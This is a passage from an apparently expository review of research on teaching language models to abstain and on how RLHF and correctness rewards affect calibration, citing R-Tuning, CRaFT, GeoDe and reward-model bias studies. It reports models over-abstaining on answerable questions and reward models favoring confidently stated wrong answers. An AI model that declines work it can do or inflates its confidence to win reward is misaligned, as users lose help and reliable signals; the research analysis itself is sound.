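| What is the capital of France? | 10 |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 7 |
| In which year did Haydn die? | 3 |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | 0 |

If the trainer samples only one answer per question, *Middlemarch* has a 30% chance of being labelled "unknown", and Haydn has a 30% chance of being labelled "known". Sampling ten answers removes most of this randomness, but the trainer then has to choose a cut-off. The table below assumes that the model learns to follow the labels exactly and that its success rates don't change.

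| Label "known" if right at least | Questions the model learns to answer | Expected right answers | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | France | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 times in 10 | France, *Middlemarch* | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 time in 10 | France, *Middlemarch*, Haydn | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 times in 10 | All four | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under the scoring rule from the first section, a right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one scores −τ. At τ = 0.5, the four rows score 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, so the middle cut-off is best. At τ = 0.85, they score 0.15, 0, −0.55 and −1.4, so the strictest cut-off is best. Choosing a cut-off therefore also means deciding how bad a wrong answer is, though papers tend to present it as a way of finding out what the model knows.

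Whatever the cut-off, the label doesn't record how often the model is right. At a cut-off of five in ten, the model gets the same kind of target for the *Middlemarch* question as for the capital of France, although it gets the *Middlemarch* question wrong 30% of the time.

### What the examples can draw on

The training can work on new questions only if something inside the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for such a difference in Anthropic's pretrained models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output component to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to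 predict the label from the question alone. This method needs no cut-off for which questions count as known, because the best prediction for a question with 20 right answers out of 30 is a probability of two thirds.

On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's predictions of whether it would answer correctly were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The predictions also changed when the prompt included relevant text. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. That estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, even though the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

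Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found a mechanism that could produce this kind of behavior. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude declines to answer by default. When the model recognizes a name in the question, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" circuit and the model answers. It declined when the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had invented. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, it began making things up once they artificially activated its familiarity signals.

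*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces some hallucinations to a model recognizing a name without knowing the fact it was asked for. The name of a well-known AI researcher such as Andrej Karpathy can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal. A question about Kalai's birthday could cause the same problem, since a model may have processed his name on hundreds of papers without encountering the date.

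Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in another model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and confirmed their effect by intervening on them, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also gives an example of the model being familiar with something without knowing the facts about it. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

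Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been fine-tuned when the researchers examined it, so fine-tuning may have created the circuit. The finding therefore doesn't show that a pretrained model declines by default, and PaLM 2-S suggests otherwise, since it guessed where Benedict was even before it was fine-tuned. A model probably learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and "I don't know" examples then teach it to decline when a name is unfamiliar. If so, such examples should work well for obscure people and badly for obscure facts about famous people.

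### Hard questions or unknown ones?

A model could also pass many of these tests by learning which questions are hard for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data, using the TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. A's average estimate of its chance of answering correctly was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. B's average was 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. So each model had learned something about itself, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

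An earlier experiment explicitly based its labels on the type of question. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to follow each answer with a probability that the answer was correct, which they believed no one had done before. They sorted addition and subtraction problems into types by operation, number of digits and format, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 problems of each type. They then used that accuracy as the target confidence for every problem of that type. In one training example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the target confidence was 19% because it usually got such problems wrong.

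They then tested the model on different problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.341 for always stating one fixed probability chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the fixed probability scored 0.153, so the training gave no advantage.

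Lin and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model that used only surface features of the problem, such as the operator and the number of digits. It did clearly worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127) but nearly matched it on problems with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290). Lin and colleagues are right that surface cues can't fully explain GPT-3's performance, but those cues could account for most of it on the problems with several right answers. They considered supervised learning less principled here than reinforcement learning with a suitable scoring rule, but used it because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

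In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) studied how much graded data this kind of training needs. They graded answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models, then trained a small set of extra weights to predict whether an answer was right. Only about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat methods based on prompting or repeated sampling, and additional answers helped less after about 5,000. The extra weights produce only a probability, so a developer still has to decide how to turn it into an abstention.

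Kapoor and colleagues explain what the weights might learn using the example of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English could predict her mistakes by recognizing which language she is speaking and looking up her error rate in it. To test how well this shortcut works, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting predictor was much worse than one trained on the real answers, but about as good as a classifier trained on the model's internal activations without changing the model. Mistral 7B, once trained, predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B predicted its own.

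This is fine for many uses, because a question that is hard for most models is usually hard for the one being used. But it matters when a model's knowledge is unusual. For example, a model with specialist medical training might learn to decline questions that it could answer but general models could not.

### Over-abstention

Over-abstention can be severe. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment in which this kind of training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. Their own results for Llama 3 8B also include the number of wrong answers, so we can work out whether the loss was worth it. The last two columns apply the scoring rule to their figures, per hundred TriviaQA questions.

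| Method | Right | Wrong | Score at τ = 0.5 | Score at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.8 | 33.2 | 16.8 | −8.2 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 53.9 | 20.8 | 16.6 | −2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on graded labels, as in R-Tuning | 45.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 2.7 |

At τ = 0.5, fine-tuning brought no benefit, since the original model did as well as any of the others without ever abstaining. At τ = 0.75, where the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, both kinds of fine-tuning beat both prompts. So a drop in accuracy from 66.8% to 45.4% looks like serious damage or a reasonable trade-off, depending on how bad a mistake is.

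Zhu and colleagues designed their own method, CRaFT, to reduce over-abstention, but it gave fewer right answers than the R-Tuning-style method, both here and on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU (53.3% against 63.9%). It did make fewer errors (9.6% against 21.6% on MMLU). It is therefore better described as a more careful way of choosing which questions to decline than as a way to reduce over-abstention.

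The training data probably contributed to this, since it contained four "I don't know" examples for every answered question. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, varied the mix while keeping the training set at 20,000 examples. As the share of answered questions rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time.

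A model can look more accurate when it is scored only on the questions it answers, because it can skip the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues scored R-Tuning this way but scored other models on all questions. They also ran the original model on the questions R-Tuning had answered. It did well on them too, so R-Tuning had selected questions the original model could already answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2026) warns that simple metrics based on refusals are biased by how often a model refuses, and proposes an index meant to avoid this.

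### Borderline questions and noisy labels

In the invented example, a cut-off of five in ten gives *Middlemarch* and Haydn opposite targets, though the model has partial knowledge of both. Zhu and colleagues found that such conflicts are common in real training sets. When they compared the model's internal representations of questions, many "I don't know" examples had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with an answered example (1 would mean that the representations point in the same direction). The model then has to learn opposite responses to questions it represents almost identically. They argue that this leads it to decline questions it could answer.

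An and colleagues call this region the "gray zone" and leave it out of the training data. Their method, GeoDe, first grades a model's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. It then fits a linear classifier, or probe, that separates known from unknown questions using the model's internal activations. GeoDe treats a question's distance from the probe's boundary as a measure of confidence. It applies the probe to fresh questions, keeps the quarter farthest from the boundary, and fine-tunes the model on those. The target is the correct answer for questions the probe classifies as known and "I don't know" for the rest.

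An and colleagues measure success with a reliability score out of 100. It combines how well the new model answers questions the original got right with how well it declines those the original got wrong. These are the results on TriviaQA for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Training data | Reliability |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning, no filtering | 75.0 |
| Farthest quarter from the boundary (GeoDe) | 77.6 |
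| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 |
| Only questions with all ten sampled answers right or all ten wrong | 76.2 |

For Llama 3 8B, GeoDe scored 77.1 and R-Tuning 74.4. The order of the three quarters supports the idea that borderline examples do harm, but the differences are small, and the simpler filter in the last row, which needs no probe, produced nearly half of the gain over R-Tuning on Qwen3. When An and colleagues filtered more strictly, keeping only the farthest 6.25% of the questions, reliability fell to 68.1, which they attributed to having too little data.

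Lucky guesses distort this score too, since it depends on sorting the test questions by a single answer from the original model. Removing the borderline questions also means the model gets no examples of where the boundary falls. If the examples cover only the capital of France and Kalai's birthday, the model can't learn from them whether to answer a borderline question about *Middlemarch*. A developer who wants answers only above 85% confidence would have to set that threshold another way.

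### New subjects and new datasets

Zhang and colleagues describe the ability to decline as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. An and Xu's results suggest it can carry over badly. They used R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, which consists of fill-in-the-blank questions about relations between things. Reliability was 79.0 on ParaRel but 49.5 on TriviaQA, 43.5 on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 39.5 on SciQ (science exam questions). Accuracy over all TriviaQA questions fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, so the model had become far too reluctant to answer.

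A broader training set seems to help. When An and colleagues used R-Tuning on the same model with TriviaQA as the training data, reliability was 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only rough. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar within a single study. Their predictor, trained on TriviaQA alone, had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for a missing word in a passage. Adding examples from LAMBADA and two other tasks raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853.

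The choice of metric explains some of the disagreement about transfer. Zhang and colleagues used average precision, which depends on how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can keep a good ranking on a new dataset and still decline most of the questions because its threshold for saying "unsure" has moved. Even on this more forgiving measure, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of six tests on subject areas missing from the training data.

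R-Tuning looks much better on questions nobody can answer. On FalseQA, the three models that Zhang and colleagues trained this way declined 87% to 97% of the questions, compared with 2% to 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. But every question in that test should have been declined, so the result doesn't show whether the models spotted the false premises or would decline nearly anything unfamiliar.

### Labels that go stale

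A label describes the model at the time of grading, but fine-tuning then changes the model. To measure this change, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then graded it again on MMLU. The probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. The model could now answer some of those questions, and continued training on the old labels would have taught it to decline them. The 69% includes rises of any size, so the share of labels that had become wrong was probably much lower.

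CRaFT uses this trial run to drop "I don't know" examples for questions on which the model was improving, then restarts training from the original model. The extra step improved Zhu and colleagues' overall index in six of eight comparisons. The choice of which examples to drop still relies on a forecast, though, because the trial run is not the same as the training run that follows.

The more thorough remedy is to grade the model again as it learns, which would bring imitation close to reinforcement learning. R-Tuning already gets its labels by comparing the model's own answers with a reference, the same kind of check that a correctness reward uses. But it does this only once, and it trains on text that the trainer has written. Kapoor and colleagues expect that building such training into a model's normal development would be difficult, because the labels would keep changing along with the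 model.

R-Tuning also makes little use of the answers it grades. If the model gives 1791 as the year of Haydn's death, that answer determines the label but is left out of the training data. The model learns to write "I don't know" instead, but the loss treats 1791 like any other text that isn't the target.

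## Whether training on ratings and correctness scores damages calibration

Training on feedback uses the wrong answers that R-Tuning discards. It gives them low scores, which makes the model less likely to produce them. This could help teach a model the limits of its knowledge, but researchers have suspected since 2022 that it makes models overconfident. The evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement arises because studies measured different kinds of confidence.

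### Early findings on preference feedback

The suspicion began with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues found their pretrained models well calibrated on such questions, but a model trained with RLHF looked overconfident. They could largely repair it by changing one number, the temperature. A model computes a raw score zᵢ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with

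pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, setting T to 2 lowers the 97% to about 77%. The favorite stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Since one adjustment for all questions did most of the repair, RLHF had probably distorted the scale more than it had destroyed information about which answers to trust.

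OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) made the problem widely known with two plots, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. Many later studies lack this comparison because their starting models had already been through some reinforcement learning. However, the plots cover only one model and only questions answered by choosing a letter from A to D.

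A model with distorted probabilities may still state a usable confidence, as in *Just Ask for Calibration*. But that study compared probabilities with stated confidence in the same RLHF models, so it doesn't show whether RLHF made stated confidence better or worse.

### Some calibration has to go

Talk of "damage" assumes that a pretrained model's calibration is worth keeping. For a model that should admit ignorance, some of it isn't. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model generates errors:

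error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

V is the set of valid responses to a question, and E is the set of plausible wrong ones. The term m is the share of responses misclassified in a hypothetical test. Half the test's responses come from the training text and half are random errors, and a response is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes responses above that threshold and how often the training text contains them.

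Take the earlier model that doesn't know Kalai's birthday and, having learned from text that always gives a date, spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". No date gets more than 1/364, so δ is 0, even though the model is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is 1, the maximum, because the training text never gives that response. (In both cases m is one half, and the bound holds.)

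Training therefore has to break this kind of calibration to stop the model from inventing birthdays. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated. But their argument doesn't justify the GPT-4 result, because on a test with four options and no way to abstain, a model loses nothing by assigning 60% to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

### Reward models prefer high confidence

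The usual explanation for overconfidence after RLHF had been that training sharpens the token probabilities. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the confidence that models state and the reward model that scores their answers.

The researchers took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line to each response stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. High confidence was a random number from 7 to 10, and low confidence a random number from 0 to 3. They then recorded which response in each pair got the higher score. The scorers included ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and a Tulu 2 model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and the trained model's own probabilities can serve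 as a reward score.

| Responses compared | ArmoRM's choices | Tulu 2 DPO's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse, no confidence stated | Better 2,737, worse 231 | Better 2,240, worse 745 |
| The same better response, with high or low confidence | High 2,884, low 89 | High 1,780, low 1,205 |
| The same worse response, with high or low confidence | High 2,598, low 374 | High 1,755, low 1,222 |
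| Better with low confidence or worse with high confidence | Better 1,198, worse 1,754 | Better 1,922, worse 1,063 |

The two middle rows matter most because the responses they compare differ only in the confidence number at the end. ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version higher 97% of the time for the better responses and 87% of the time for the worse ones. This bias could outweigh the quality of the answer. ArmoRM scored the worse response higher in 8% of the original pairs, but in 59% when the worse response stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence. Tulu 2 had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

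Leng and colleagues point out that reward models' training data generally contain no explicit confidence scores. ArmoRM may therefore never have learned to penalize a confidence score of 9 on a wrong answer. Their experiment tested numerical scores, so it didn't measure how strongly reward models favor "certainly" over "probably".

### Does the bias reach the language model?

Training on ratings and correctness scores can damage calibration, though the evidence is weaker than the counts above suggest. Leng and colleagues first compared public models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The preference-trained versions gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions used more of the scale.

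They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, and tested both on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. They describe calibration as worse after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone. But in their results, calibration error (ECE) fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons, nine of them with Llama. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell in 15.

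Llama's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, help explain this. With written reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. When a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which here rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. Average confidence was already near 100% before PPO, so RLHF had little room to worsen calibration by raising it.

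The training prompts in those runs never included requests for confidence, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect the results. A variant that included such requests in a quarter of the single-turn prompts is a better test of that effect. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, Llama's ECE was 0.222 in this variant, against 0.173 after ordinary PPO, and its AUROC was 0.51 instead of 0.58. Its average confidence was about 99.7%. Mistral followed the pattern less closely, and with written reasoning its ECE was lower in the variant on five of the six datasets.

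Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The other keeps the reward model and adjusts its score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. High confidence then raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, this cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046. AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the model had learned to state lower numbers without getting better at telling which answers were right. A version for DPO did more. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72.

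Both repairs rely on the reward model's preference instead of checking whether an answer is true, so they could reward high confidence in a popular misconception.

### Repairing token probabilities

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, return to token probabilities on multiple-choice questions and attribute poor calibration to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that reflected their preferences would favor it 70% to 30%, but preference training pushes the model well past 70%. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The explanation is plausible, but their main experiments test their method for restoring calibration rather than whether preference collapse causes the problem.

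Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but they chose four models for their poor calibration. Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used a version from another developer. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

To repair the calibration, they fine-tuned each model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions from three exam datasets. The table compares ECE, in percentage points, on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

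| Model | After preference training | With adjusted temperature | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Adjusting the temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning removed more, and accuracy rose by one to four points. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam not in the training data, fine-tuning was far better for Olmo and Mistral, the two methods were about equal for Llama, and temperature adjustment was better for Vicuna. The fine-tuned models kept most of the gains from preference training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, their responses beat those of the original models 46% to 62% of the time.

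This repair trains the model to imitate answers written by others, the method that Schulman said teaches models to guess. It improves the model's token probabilities without teaching it to abstain. Copying correct letters teaches the model how often each letter is right, but the prompt tells it to answer with a single letter, so it still answers every question. A developer could use the better probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer.

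Xiao and colleagues also found that accuracy and good calibration don't always go together. When they trained Llama on the text of the questions as well as the answers, accuracy on the exam datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but ECE was 9.0 points even with an extra term in the loss to reduce it. The added accuracy didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge. Training only to reduce calibration error nearly eliminated it, but accuracy was 25%, the same as random guessing.

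### Why a right-or-wrong reward never favors abstaining

A correctness reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences, but it is equivalent to the scoring rule from the first section with τ = 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, and abstaining scores 0. Even a random guess at Kalai's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

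Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever the model believes. They assume a finite list of plausible responses, at least one of which the grader will mark correct. The responses' chances of being correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero. That response has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

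The proof identifies the best policy under this reward, but not how quickly training will reach it. Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each sampled answer with its group's average, as described earlier. The sign of an answer's "advantage" decides whether it becomes more or less likely:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model tries the Haydn question sixteen times and produces two right answers, ten wrong ones and four abstentions. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, while each wrong answer or abstention gets about −0.4, so training discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as an invented year.

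If all sixteen attempts to give Kalai's birthday fail, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore discourages abstaining through questions the model sometimes gets right. The model learns to guess on questions it never gets right only if the habit generalizes, which Kang and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect. Rewards that give credit for uncertainty can change these incentives.

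### The same incentive in benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument about rewards to the tests developers use to compare models. In their simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these, but its accuracy would then fall on most public leaderboards.

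"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one that contains hallucinations, so an admission of ignorance could score below a partly invented answer. People rating answers for RLHF might well prefer the partly invented answer too.

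To show how scoring affects which methods developers adopt, researchers tested a simple remedy for hallucination on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the remedy. But with a one-point penalty for each error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The remedy also lowered accuracy and raised the penalized score for the other three leading models tested.

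Adding penalties for errors isn't enough on its own, because no one agrees on how large they should be, and a model that does best under one penalty may do badly under another. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state its own penalty, which they call an "open rubric". One model can then do well under every penalty by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

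With open rubrics, their remedy improved all four models' scores, including when errors carried no penalty. The no-penalty result is less impressive than it sounds, because they changed the procedure for those questions so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when the two disagreed.

GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are a better example. In Kalai and colleagues' own run without a stated rubric, o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, at 20.6% against GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, and had scored lower because it abstained on 63% of them. Ordinary accuracy therefore reflected how often each model guessed as well as how much it could answer correctly.

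These experiments don't measure how much benchmarks have shaped training. That part of the argument relies on developers choosing data and methods by headline accuracy, which is likely but hard for outsiders to check. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in open rubrics, which is that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to adjust to a stated penalty in tests but keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

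### How correctness rewards sharpen probabilities

Rewarding correctness also encourages a model to be overconfident in the answers it does give. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain that imitation minimises the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning maximises reward, so even a slight advantage for one answer keeps raising its probability.

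A small invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a model can't tell a set of two-option questions apart, and option A is right for 60% of them. Let q be the probability it gives to A. The imitation loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. The expected correctness reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. A model that samples its answers at q = 0.6 is right 52% of the time, and one that always picks A is right 60% of the time. The reward pays for the extra accuracy and charges nothing for the false certainty.

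Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a strong enough penalty would limit how far q moves. In this example, a penalty of strength β multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(0.2/β) at the optimum. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes that factor e²⁰⁰, so the penalty would hardly matter if training reached the optimum. Yaldiz and colleagues used no penalty.

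### Overconfidence that was already there

Yaldiz and colleagues measured the token probability of the final answer. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 CommonsenseQA questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a correctness reward. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 80.5% | 16.8 |
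| After supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 6.0 |
| After GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but supervised fine-tuning left the model much better calibrated. GRPO still lowered calibration error (ECE) in all twelve combinations of three model sizes and four datasets. Yaldiz and colleagues credit most of this fall to higher accuracy, with confidence still close to certainty. By the same addition as before, the 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from about 97% to 99%. Their starting models had already been through reinforcement learning, since Xie and colleagues note that Qwen3's standard training ends with GRPO.

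Another experiment helps explain why the overconfidence persists. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the original models. On CommonsenseQA, at least 97% of the responses gave the final answer a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only favor some of a model's responses over others, and almost none of these were cautious.

Next, they replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 99% of CommonsenseQA cases, again with near certainty. The final token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, but is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound, because any real doubt was settled earlier in the text.

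This makes the confound noted in the first section serious. Only the GRPO model reasoned before answering, so the supervised model's probability was read before any reasoning could settle the answer. Some of the gap between 6.0 and 14.8 may come from the reasoning rather than the reward. Separating the two effects would require a supervised model that reasons first or a GRPO model that answers directly.

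Yaldiz and colleagues' own remedy is to train the final token separately, pushing it toward certainty when the answer is right and toward an even spread over the options when it is wrong. This reduced ECE to 10.6 points, with an accuracy of 82.4%.

### Supervised training on the model's own answers

Xie and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same 35,000 training samples. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Both are token probabilities, though the second is a judgment of an answer already written. The averages cover seven tests:

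| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues say in their summary that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the table supports this only for DPO's AUROC. ECE fell under both methods, which means calibration improved, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. As in the previous study, the original model had already been trained with GRPO, so its ECE of 0.163 may include earlier damage, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

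To examine this overconfidence on TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues sorted the original model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the top six groups, confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. More confident answers still tended to be more accurate, but among these groups the differences in confidence appeared only in later decimal places. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence ranged from 0.12 in the lowest group to 0.94 in the highest, and accuracy from 5% to 98%.

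This matters to a developer who wants to act on a model's confidence score. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the fine-tuned one.

The supervised model's advantage isn't evidence for imitation in general, because it was fine-tuned on grades of its own answers, much the same information a correctness reward uses. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, it learned from those of its own answers that had been checked as correct. It also learned to answer "Yes" or "No" about a mix of its own right and wrong attempts. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when Xie and colleagues used the model's own solutions, but fell to 83.1% when they used the solutions that came with GSM8K.

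Their version of DPO also has a flaw. For GSM8K and TriviaQA answers, the rejected response in each pair was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer a right answer to no answer, but never learned that it might be better not to answer than to be wrong.

### Better stated confidence, less abstention

After training on correctness, a model's token probabilities can stay overconfident even as its stated confidence improves. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that models trained to reason state better-calibrated confidence on reasoning tasks but answer "I don't know" to factual questions less often. Both results make sense, because a model working on a maths problem can check its steps and notice a contradiction before it states how sure it is, but reasoning can't recover a birthday it never learned. A longer chain of thought may instead give it more material for a plausible guess.

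The evidence on abstention is less favorable to correctness rewards. AbstentionBench found that models trained to reason abstained less on questions that should not get a direct answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. The second study is more direct evidence about the reward, since reasoning models often differ from their predecessors in other ways.

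Neither is strong evidence about facts a particular model doesn't know, for which *Thinking Out Loud* is more relevant. But the reward works the same way in both cases. If every training question has an answer, training never includes a case where declining is the right response, and a correctness reward does nothing to encourage it.

The table sets out these findings by type of feedback and sense of calibration.

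| Feedback | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference feedback | Calibration worsened in GPT-4. Adjusting the temperature or fine-tuning on correct answers repairs much of the error in other models. | Reward models favor high numbers, but after PPO, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. | Depends on the raters. A rubric like WildBench's could put "I don't know" below a partly false answer. |
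| Correctness reward | Existing overconfidence mostly remains. ECE fell somewhat in Qwen3 models that had already had reinforcement learning. | Improved on reasoning tasks in *Thinking Out Loud*. | Fell on factual questions and on unanswerable ones. The reward never favors it. |

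## Rewards that make admitting ignorance pay

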